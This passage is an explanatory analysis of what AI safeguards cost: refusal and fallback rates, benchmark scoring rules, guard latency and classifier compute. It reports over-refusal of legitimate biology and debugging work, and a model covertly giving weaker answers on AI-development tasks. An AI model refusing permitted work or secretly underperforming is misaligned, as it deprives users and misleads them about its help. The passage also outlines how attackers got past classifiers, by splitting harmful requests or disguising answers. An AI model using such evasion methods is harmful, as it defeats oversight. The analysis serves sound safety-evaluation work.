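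Anthropic also reported very low over-refusal, but that finding concerned prompts about its general usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Biology requests could still be rerouted often, and biologists were interrupted far more than a reader who saw only that finding would have expected.

### How often the system rerouted requests

Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company that had access before the release, ran its Intelligence Index with the fallback on and counted how many tasks went to Opus 4.8. Two other tests gave very different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports the results of one, a set of long computer tasks called Agents' Last Exam. Endor Labs, a security vendor, ran the other on 200 security-relevant coding tasks.

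| Who counted | What they counted | Rerouted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | All Intelligence Index tasks | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Artificial Analysis | Office-work tasks in GDPval-AA | 2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long computer tasks | About 35% |
| Endor Labs | Security-relevant coding tasks | 0% |

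These figures can all be right. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions, which are common in benchmarks and rare in everyday use. Endor Labs reported zero, while Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. A likely explanation is that fixing a program looks more like ordinary coding than like an attack, even when the bug is a security hole.

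The units also differ. Anthropic's figure counts sessions, so a session with ten rerouted requests counts the same as a session with one. When Artificial Analysis tested the successor model, Fable 5.1, in September, it reported that fallbacks had served about 4% of output tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes. This doesn't show whether fallbacks had become rarer since June, when the figure was 8% of tasks, because rerouted answers may be longer or shorter than average.

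A single fallback can also affect more than one answer. Under Anthropic's later rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, published in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If each request has an independent 1% chance of triggering a fallback, and a user sends 20 requests in one conversation without ever switching back, the weaker model will write about 10% of the answers on average. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a document can trigger the switch even if the user typed nothing unusual.

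Users pay for some rerouted and blocked requests. The Decoder reported that rerouted requests to Fable 5 still counted toward the bill. Under the later rules for Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including those that the biology classifier stops. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges.

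### What the scoring rule decides

Evaluators had to decide what to do with tasks that Fable 5 hadn't answered itself. Vals AI met so many refusals through the API that it reran refused tasks on Opus 4.8, which mainly affected four of its benchmarks. It also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives both sets:

| Benchmark | With answers from Opus 4.8 | With refusals as failures |
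|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (economically useful work) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, the change of rule moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. To see why, let $r$ be the share of questions that Fable 5 refuses, $s$ its accuracy on the rest, and $w$ the accuracy of Opus 4.8 on the refused ones. The two scores are

$$A = (1-r)\,s + r\,w \qquad\text{and}\qquad B = (1-r)\,s$$

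The gap $A-B$ equals $r\,w$, the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. On GPQA Diamond this was 37.6%, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because that is the total share of failures when refusals count as failures.

Score $A$ is the accuracy a user gets with the fallback on, and $B$ is the accuracy a developer gets without it. The filter lowers accuracy by $r\,(u-w)$, where $u$ is the accuracy Fable 5 would have had on the refused questions, and neither score measures this loss. For users with the fallback on, the loss on GPQA Diamond can't have been more than 6.82 points, since they got 93.18% right. Opus 4.8 was good enough at these questions that rerouting about four in ten of them did little harm. Without the fallback, developers scored 37.6 points lower.

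The same formula explains why the Vals Index hardly moved. The tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 solved made up only 0.22% of the total. The classifiers would barely matter to an accounting firm, but a chemistry department that read only the overall index would badly underestimate their effect.

Some evaluators used a third rule and looked separately at the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When the safeguards diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. Weighting the diverted tasks at 35% and the rest at 65% would give about 21.0%, so the evaluators must have counted or weighted the tasks in some other way.

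The difference between 22.8% and 17.6% isn't a reliable measure of the damage from rerouting, because the two figures come from different tasks and the diverted ones may have been harder to begin with. Measuring the damage would require running the unrestricted model, Mythos 5, on the diverted tasks, but it wasn't publicly available.

Evaluators without that access can still publish enough for readers to work out the rest. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with fallbacks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 79.03% when fallback-assisted tasks were counted as failures. It also reports that 23 of the 267 tasks were fallback-assisted. The gap between the scores is 16 tasks, so the system solved 16 of the 23 with a weaker model's help. Without the count of 23, a reader couldn't tell whether the system had solved most of the fallback-assisted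 tasks or only a few.

Even a full set of scores doesn't measure all the work lost to refusals. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that most of Fable 5.1's refusals on several of its benchmarks came after the model had begun the analysis. In the median case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. A refusal rate counts these late refusals the same as immediate ones, even though they waste more time and money.

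### Why Anthropic chose a broad filter

Anthropic knew the classifiers would stop many harmless requests. It put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, according to the system card, and set the classifiers to react to requests it knew were probably benign. Anthropic called this a safety margin and said it was much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and gave its reasons in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user biological capabilities that were unavailable elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial requests in biology also look alike, and people who want to do harm can exploit the resemblance. For example, makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic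 components of snake venom. Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers.

The broad filter looks like a good choice compared with delaying the release. During a delay, biologists would have used Opus 4.8 anyway, and everyone else would have had to wait. The case is weaker when the comparison is with a narrower filter, which biologists would have preferred, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell how soon the company could have built one that was equally safe. The case also weakens the longer a broad filter stays in place, and Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August.

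Complaints came quickly, some from people close to Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, welcomed the release but described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the model would turn away people using AI to study cancer.

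The defenses also affected people whose work had nothing to do with biology. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after the launch and brought it back that summer with added safeguards. Mercor, which tests models on professional work, then reran its software engineering benchmark. The success rate fell from 61.3% to 59.3% on tasks that involve connecting systems, and from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involve finding faults from the logs and other data of running software. Results on Mercor's separate test of agentic work hardly changed. Finding out why a system fails can look like searching for a way to break it, which may be why the drop was concentrated in fault-finding tasks. The re-released model still came first on the software benchmark, so reporting only its rank would have hidden the drop.

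### A restriction that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 still answered requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective and didn't tell users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had promised in its launch post to tell users about fallbacks, but the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic described the restriction in a paragraph of the 319-page system card.

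Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude might speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break those terms. Secrecy helps with enforcement because a person who sees a notice knows to rephrase the request or use another model.

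It also meant that honest users could mistake a deliberately poor answer for the model's best. Goldman described a strong reaction within hours, including from safety researchers who usually sided with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, said it was appalling to lose access for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power.

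The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The revised system card of June 11 describes a visible fallback to an Opus model instead. The restriction remained, so the change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection.

Outsiders would have struggled to discover the restriction by testing. With a trigger rate of 0.03%, someone sending random everyday requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and nothing in the reply would show it. A tester who knew where to look could do better by comparing tasks in AI development with similar tasks in other fields. If a restriction cut the success rate from 60% to 50%, the tester would need nearly 400 tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would then have to rule out that the AI tasks were harder.

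Such a test can show that a model does worse on some subject, but not how many users are affected, because only the provider has the traffic data. The 0.03% figure was Anthropic's own estimate. Some evaluators couldn't run their usual tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps part of its reasoning benchmark secret, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms. To measure a hidden loss properly, an outside evaluator would need the unrestricted model for comparison and a count of interventions from the provider's logs.

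## Added delay

A slower answer is easier to notice than a weaker one, but a delay figure still depends on what researchers time and which requests they send. Wang and colleagues calculate extra delay from the average response times with and without the defense:

$$\text{extra delay} = T_{\text{guardrail + LLM}} - T_{\text{LLM}}$$

An outsider can time a commercial chatbot's responses but usually can't switch off its defenses to time it without them, so researchers tend to test defenses that they run themselves.

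### First words, full answers and slow requests

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a person notices the time to the first word. A program that needs the whole answer has to wait for the last word. A defense can greatly lengthen one of these times and barely change the other.

An average also doesn't show how much the delay varies between requests. Suppose 100 harmless requests each take 10 seconds without a defense. A filter adds 0.05 seconds to 95 of them and 4 seconds to the other five, which it sends to a slower second check.

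| Response time | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.00 s | 10.25 s |
| Median (half of requests are at least this fast) | 10.00 s | 10.05 s |
| 95th percentile (95% are at least this fast) | 10.00 s | 10.05 s |
| 99th percentile | 10.00 s | 14.00 s |

The mean response time rises by 2.5%, but the slowest 5% of requests take 40% longer. Engineers call the response times of these slowest requests tail latency. Even the 95th percentile does not reflect this delay, because the slow requests begin just above it. Someone who sends 20 requests has about a 64% chance of at least one 4-second delay.

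In *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's report on its own security filter, about 90% of requests need only a first check, and the rest go on to a second. The filter's median time is 53 milliseconds and its mean is 104. The 90th percentile is 60 milliseconds, but the 95th is 571. The vendor compares its mean with competitors' published times and ranks fastest, although about one request in ten takes roughly ten times as long as the median. The figures also leave out newly started servers and queues during bursts of traffic, which would both lengthen the tail.

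Heavier traffic can also make the slowest responses slower. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard model whose median time stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds as traffic grew from 5 to 50 requests per second. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, exceeding the designers' limit of 100. These times cover only the call to the guard model, so users would also wait for the network and the surrounding software.

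### When the check runs

Suppose a model shows its first word after 0.5 seconds and finishes a 500-token answer after 10 seconds. A guard model takes 2 seconds to return a verdict. A streaming check, which scores each token as the model writes it, takes 2 milliseconds per token.

| When the check runs | First word | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Before the model starts | 2.5 s | 12 s |
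| While the model writes, with the answer held back | 2 s | 10 s |
| After the model finishes | 12 s | 12 s |
| On every token | 0.5 s | 11 s |

DoubtProbe uses the arrangement in the third row. Yin and colleagues start the defense and the model together and withhold the model's output until the verdict arrives, so the slower of the two largely determines the total time. If the verdict arrives before the model finishes, the full answer isn't delayed, but the user may wait longer to see the first words.

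A check that runs in parallel with the model can avoid adding delay if it has its own hardware. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which applies guards to encrypted prompts, used a machine with two GPUs and found no extra delay for any of its three guards. Each verdict was ready before the model finished a 200-token answer, though the guards still used computation and memory on the second GPU.

The result was different when the checks and the answers shared a server. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) studied cases where a user's message conflicts with higher-priority instructions, as it does in many jailbreaks. They used Gemma-4-31B-IT for both the answers and the checks, and timed 96 harmless requests five times each.

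| Check | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 s | 116.5 s |
| On the input, in parallel | 54.8 s | 125.9 s |
| On the output, afterwards | 69.4 s | 154.5 s |

The parallel check still added 8 seconds to the median, probably because it competed with the answers for the same GPUs. The output check added almost 23 seconds to the median and 38 seconds to the 95th percentile, but it can catch a model that interprets its instructions correctly and then violates them, which an input check can't. None of the timed requests contained a conflict, so the figures exclude the time needed to restart or rewrite an answer after a check detects a conflict.

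A streaming check avoids the long wait for the first word. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads the protected model's internal activity and scores each token before releasing it. In a test on Qwen3-8B with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, the check raised the time to the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds and the time to the full answer from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or about 12%. Someone reading along would hardly notice, because the model still produced about 47 tokens per second, but a program that needs the full answer would wait 2.4 seconds longer. The test ran one request at a time, so the delay on a busy server could differ.

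Streaming also means that users may see part of a harmful answer. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a user asked for euphemistic ridicule of someone's weight. The check stopped the answer at token 105, after the user had received the first four taunts. Holding back the whole answer until it had been checked could have prevented this, but would have made every user wait.

### Guards that reason before judging

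A language model can read many tokens of a prompt at once, but it writes one token at a time. A guard that gives a one-token verdict, like the one in *Persona Guardrail*, can therefore be very fast. GuardReasoner, by contrast, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

Wang and colleagues compared the delay added by 13 versions of existing guards on Nvidia H800 GPUs, using harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and OR-Bench. Most added no more than about half a second. The perplexity filter, Llama Guard, SelfDefend and Prompt Guard added almost no delay. SelfDefend calls a full language model, but it adds little delay because it runs alongside the protected model. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues name GradientCuff and GuardReasoner (Pre), the version that checks inputs, as the slowest. Though slow, GuardReasoner (Pre) also had the lowest average attack success rate of all the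 guards.

Output checks were slower than input checks by the same model. Wang and colleagues' rescaled scores for OR-Bench run from 0 for the fastest guard to 100 for the slowest. Llama Guard scored 0 as an input check and 5 as an output check, WildGuard 12 and 26, and GuardReasoner 82 and 100. GradientCuff was third slowest at 76, after both versions of GuardReasoner.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference in delay between input and output checks by noting that an output check must wait for the model to finish. This matters if the input check runs while the model is generating or blocks some requests early. But if each check runs in series with the model and every request passes, the user waits for one answer and one verdict either way. Any difference must then come from the check itself, perhaps because an output guard has to read the answer as well as the prompt.

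### How blocking can look like speed

When Wang and colleagues timed guards under attack, some input checks had a negative extra delay. The systems were faster with the guard than without it, because a blocked request gets a short refusal instead of a full answer. Suppose that a check takes $g$ seconds before the model starts, that it blocks a share $b$ of requests, and that a full answer takes $T$ seconds. If refusals take no time, then

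$$\text{extra delay} = g - b\,T$$

If a filter takes half a second to check each request and an answer takes 10 seconds, the average added delay becomes negative once the filter blocks more than 5% of requests, because blocked requests skip the answer. On a test set where the filter blocks 45% of requests, the average added delay is −4 seconds, but users whose requests pass wait half a second longer.

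Even on harmless requests, the average response time can hide a filter's delay, because requests blocked by mistake skip the time needed to generate an answer. SelfDefend (Direct) blocked 22.1% of requests on OR-Bench. At that rate, a filter that runs before 10-second answers could take up to 2.2 seconds per check without raising the average response time. A fair figure therefore has to come from harmless requests that pass the filter.

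Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by using harmless prompts and turning off blocking but still running every calculation. They also fixed the length of the answers, so the model produced the same text with and without the check. Otherwise, a defense that makes a model write shorter answers would appear to speed it up. An evaluator who can't turn off blocking can at least compare requests that got a full answer both times, and report the share of blocked requests separately.

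### Attacks that stop at the first success

Delay measured during attacks can also make a weak defense look fast. Many automated attacks keep trying until one attempt works. Suppose an attack can make up to 20 attempts and each answer takes 10 seconds without a defense. A weak defense adds 1 second per attempt and fails on the second, so the attack ends after 22 seconds. A strong defense adds only half a second per attempt but withstands all 20, which takes 210 seconds. By total time, the strong defense looks almost ten times slower, although it adds half as much delay to each request.

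Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026), in *Capability-Routed Guard*, tried to correct for this. Their defense uses a smaller model to work out what the user is really asking and how risky the request is. It then blocks the request, passes it on, or passes it on but limits how much the protected model can reason, and then audits the answer. To compare the speed of different defenses, Liu and colleagues timed only the harmful requests that each defense had stopped. By this measure, Capability-Routed Guard took about as long as Goal Prioritization and IntentionReasoner, and much less time than Answer-Then-Check and SecurityLingua.

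Averaging a defense's time over only the attacks it stops avoids rewarding it for failing early, but the averages for two defenses may then cover different requests. Against an attack called CoT-Hijacking, Capability-Routed Guard stopped 88% of attempts and Answer-Then-Check stopped 5%. A weak defense's average time on the few attacks it stops may be a poor estimate of its time on the rest.

The measure also leaves out harmless requests, which make up nearly all ordinary traffic. Capability-Routed Guard probably delays these more than it delays attacks. When it blocks an attack at the start, it doesn't call the slower protected model, but a harmless request goes through the initial analysis, the model's answer and the audit, and sometimes another attempt by a fallback model if the first refuses. A provider choosing between these defenses would mainly need to know how long harmless requests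 take.

### Agents and robots

A half-second delay rarely matters in a chat, but it can matter when an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, must wait for a guard to check each action. Fifty such checks add 25 seconds. The mean check time predicts the total delay better than the median does. The mean in *Gate AI* gives a total of about 5.2 seconds for 50 checks, while the median gives only 2.7.

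In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guards on agents that act as household robots in a simulator. The project has the same lead author as the H800 tests. For 300 safe tasks, the team calculated a latency ratio, the average time per task with the guard divided by the average time without it. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 to plan the robot's actions, and in the GPT-4o runs they also measured the guard's own working time.

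| Guard | Method | Guard's own time per task | Ratio with GPT-4o | Ratio with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules before each action | 0.00 s | 1.03 | Slightly above 1 |
| Llama Guard and EMBGuard (eight versions) | A classifier checks the request or the plan | 0.12–0.60 s | 0.96–1.15 | 0.91–2.22 |
| MADRA | Several model agents debate the request | 9.72 s | 2.67 | 4.70 |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts safety rules to the scene, then the guard checks the plan | 7.59 s | 2.77 | 15.05 |
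| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about each action | 22.81 s | 4.45 | 20.40 |

Checking every action adds little delay if the check is simple. AgentSpec matches text and object states against rules, which takes practically no time, while RoboSafe needs a language model to reason at every step. But AgentSpec gave the least protection. With GPT-4o, attacks caused the intended harm in the simulator 48% of the time without a guard, 36% with AgentSpec and 6% with RoboSafe.

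The ratios understate some delays because they include safe tasks that a guard blocked, which end early. With GPT-4o, RoboSafe blocked 91% of the safe tasks, and the average task still took more than four times as long. With DeepSeek, the version of Llama Guard that checks the text of the plan had a ratio of 0.91, which looks like a gain in speed, but it blocked 18% of the safe tasks. The same added seconds also produce a higher ratio on an agent that is faster without a guard, so a ratio measured on one agent can't be used to predict the delay on another.

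For a robot, it also matters how soon a guard stops an attack. When the text version of Llama Guard checked the request, it stopped attacks after 2 to 6% of the time the unguarded agent took on the same tasks. When it checked the finished plan instead, it stopped them after 30 to 88% of that time. RoboGuard took up to 3.8 times as long as the unguarded agent, because each rejected plan led to another round of planning. AgentSpec and RoboSafe often intervened after the robot had carried out some of its actions, which it can't withhold the way a chatbot can withhold an answer.

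## Added compute and memory

A provider can hide much of a check's delay by running the check on separate hardware, but it still has to pay for that hardware. Companies and researchers report the extra compute and memory as operations per token, percentage overhead, GPU memory, parameter count or price. Two defenses can rank in opposite orders depending on which measure is used, and a percentage means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

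### Why the units disagree

Operations per token is the most direct measure of added compute. In an ordinary language model, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of operations per token is roughly twice the number of parameters. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations for each token it reads or writes.

That rule fails for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open guard models that reason about a policy written by the developer. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters, but Microsoft's catalog page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists only 3.6 billion as active. The model therefore needs about 7.2 billion operations per token, slightly fewer than the 4-billion-parameter guard needs.

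The ranking reverses for memory, because all 21 billion parameters have to be available. TechInformed reports that the larger model fits on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. At the common 16 bits per parameter it would need 42 gigabytes, so its developers must have compressed it. The 4-billion-parameter guard would need only 8 gigabytes even without compression. A running guard also stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for each conversation it is processing, and this cache grows as the text gets longer.

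Price can diverge from both compute and memory use. OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, lists *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) at 7.5 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. If a guard reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, rather than answering with a single word, the operations roughly double but the price rises fivefold. This is probably because hardware is less efficient at writing tokens one by one than at reading many together. According to Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page, developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, so the compute used by a single guard also depends on that setting.

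A guard model's percentage overhead also depends on the size of the model it protects. If both process the same tokens, a 4-billion-parameter guard adds 100% to the compute of a model its own size and about 15% to that of a 27-billion-parameter model. Companies also use different denominators. OpenAI said that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the compute of the undefended model. That is about 19% of total compute, which is closer to OpenAI's figure.

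### Where the 23.7% came from

Sharma and colleagues guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one that checked the prompt and one that scored the answer token by token. Both were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%.

The 23.7% is an estimate from prices rather than a count of operations. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. They then applied Anthropic's list prices. Per million tokens, Sonnet cost 3 dollars for input and 15 for output at the time, and Haiku cost 0.80 and 4. The input classifier reads the prompt and writes one token, and the output classifier reads the answer and writes none, so the overhead is

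$$\frac{0.80 \times (19{,}323 + 607) + 4 \times 1}{3 \times 19{,}323 + 15 \times 607} \approx 0.238$$

This estimate agrees with the published figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point. List prices include profit margins, which may differ between models, so the overhead measured in operations could be higher or lower. The estimate assumes that the provider caches the classifiers' fixed instructions and runs the output classifier once on the finished answer.

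The overhead depends heavily on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. With a 500-token question and a 500-token answer, the same classifiers would add only about 9%, because most of the compute goes to generating text and the classifiers generate almost none. With very long prompts and short answers, the overhead would approach 27%.

About 97% of the tokens the two classifiers read are in prompts, so the output classifier accounts for only about 3% of their combined compute. In a test on prompts from human attackers, the ASR was about 14% with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that remained, although the test doesn't show how well it would have done alone.

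An earlier prototype used classifiers as large as the protected model, which by the same arithmetic would have added about 89%. Switching to Haiku greatly reduced this overhead. But Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust, so a provider that keeps shrinking its classifiers will probably lose some protection.

### Reusing the protected model's work

A separate classifier repeats work that the protected model has already done, since both have to interpret the same prompt. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested ways to avoid this repetition. They tried a linear probe, which multiplies the protected model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results. They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier that shares all the earlier layers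 with the model.

The study compared these methods with separate classifiers that used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the protected model. The test prompts included harmless requests and disguised requests about biological weapons.

| Method | Cost relative to the protected model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe averaged over the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
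| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About as good as the 25% classifier |

The 0.1% and 4.25% figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential. The first probe did badly because a dangerous sentence in a long prompt barely changes the average. The moving average gives the most weight to recent tokens and keeps the highest score it reaches, so a short dangerous passage can still trigger it.

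Cunningham and colleagues also tested cascades, which use an expensive check only on what a cheap first check flags. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of the two checks and $p$ the share of requests that go on to the second. A request that stops at the first check costs $c_1$, and an escalated one costs $c_1+c_2$, so the average is

$$(1-p)\,c_1 + p\,(c_1+c_2) = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

Since attacks are rare, $p$ is almost entirely the share of harmless requests that the first check flags. If the second check uses as much compute as the protected model and receives 5% of requests, the total overhead is 5.1% with a moving-average probe as the first check and 9.25% with a retrained layer. The retrained layer detects more, but it adds 4.25% by itself, so the total can't fall below that. This fits their finding that the probe was the best first stage when the total had to stay under 5%.

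Some of these cascades use less than a tenth as much compute as the full-sized classifier, with no significant loss of detection. But they were tested on a fixed set of attacks, and the human-written ones were designed to beat other classifiers. An attacker who learns to get past the weak first check never faces the strong one. Cunningham and colleagues also measured detection at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, whereas Anthropic later ran a system that flagged 0.05% of production queries.

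### The successor, step by step

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic tried to make its classifiers stronger while using less compute. Attackers had found two weaknesses in the earlier design. They could get past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through innocent material and having the model reassemble it. They could also get past the output classifier, which didn't see the prompt, by having the model disguise its answer as harmless.

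Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This made disguises easier to recognize, but it also increased the defense's compute by half, because a model the size of Haiku now checked the answers instead of a smaller one.

The next version was a cascade. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit, then the average cost is

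$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.433$$

The first stage accounts for $0.333/0.433$, or 77%, of this total, as the paper reports. Running the second classifier on everything would take about 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. The paper reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, so a newer model and better software must have contributed the remaining factor of about 2.3, at least as much as the cascade did. The paper attributes a threefold reduction to the updated second classifier alone, which is slightly more than that remaining factor.

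Sending fewer requests to the second stage would have saved little more compute, since even sending none would have reduced it only from 0.433 to 0.333. To save more, the first stage had to use less compute, and Anthropic used a linear probe for it.

The probe reads the protected model's internal activity at every layer. If there are $L$ layers with $d$ numbers each, it needs $Ld$ multiplications and about as many additions per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* works through an example with Google's Gemma 3 27B, using 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

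$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token}$$

A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. The probe's weights would take up less than half a megabyte at 16 bits each, and the running average needs only one stored number per conversation.

Training such a probe is harder than running it. Anthropic's training labels mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score a response while the model is still writing it, and a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Anthropic therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't easily trigger a block. It also gave the most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest, so that the probe isn't penalized for treating a harmless opening as harmless.

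On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as its second-stage classifier. Combining the probe with the second-stage classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it, and the final decision uses a weighted average of both scores.

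With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the formula reduces to $p\,c_2$, or 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of the previous cascade's 0.433, which matches the reported saving. These figures are averages, however. If a surge of suspicious traffic sent every request to the second stage, the final system's classifier compute would rise about 18-fold, and the previous cascade's about threefold. The second-stage classifier also has to stay loaded in memory even when hardly any requests reach it, so a provider with little traffic would save much less memory than compute.

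### Compute, refusals and attacks together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four systems on relative compute, refusals and resistance to human attackers, who earned bounties for successful attacks. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
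|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is too large to be due to chance, but the evidence on robustness is weaker because the attackers found only 21 vulnerabilities in all. At the last generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries instead of one. If the two systems were equally robust, a gap at least this large in the final system's favor would occur about 15% of the time.

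The conditions also changed between campaigns. The four systems protected different Claude models, and before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced half of the questions and raised the maximum bounty from $25,000 to $35,000. It also gave attackers sample questions and grading guides, which should have made the later systems easier to break, so the count alone understates the final system's performance.

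Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. This is encouraging, but the first generation shows that further effort can matter a great deal. Its prototype withstood 183 active participants for more than 3,000 hours. Anthropic then put an updated version online for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, according to the company's announcement of the first system. One universal jailbreak was found near the end of that week. Experts outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

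### A percentage of what?

The 3.5% in the table is easy to misread as the cost that the final system adds to Claude. It is actually a percentage of the last generation's classifiers. If those added 23.7% to the cost of the undefended model, the final system adds

$$0.035 \times 23.7\% \approx 0.8\%$$

On the same assumption, the exchange classifier would add about 36% and the two-stage cascade about 6.6%. The assumption is shaky, though, because the last-generation system in the table differs slightly from the one whose added compute Sharma and colleagues reported. The system in the table used a smaller output classifier and protected a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

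*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, puts the added compute at about 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", which roughly agrees with the 0.8% figure. But the deployed system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a much lower list price than Opus 4. The same classifiers would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

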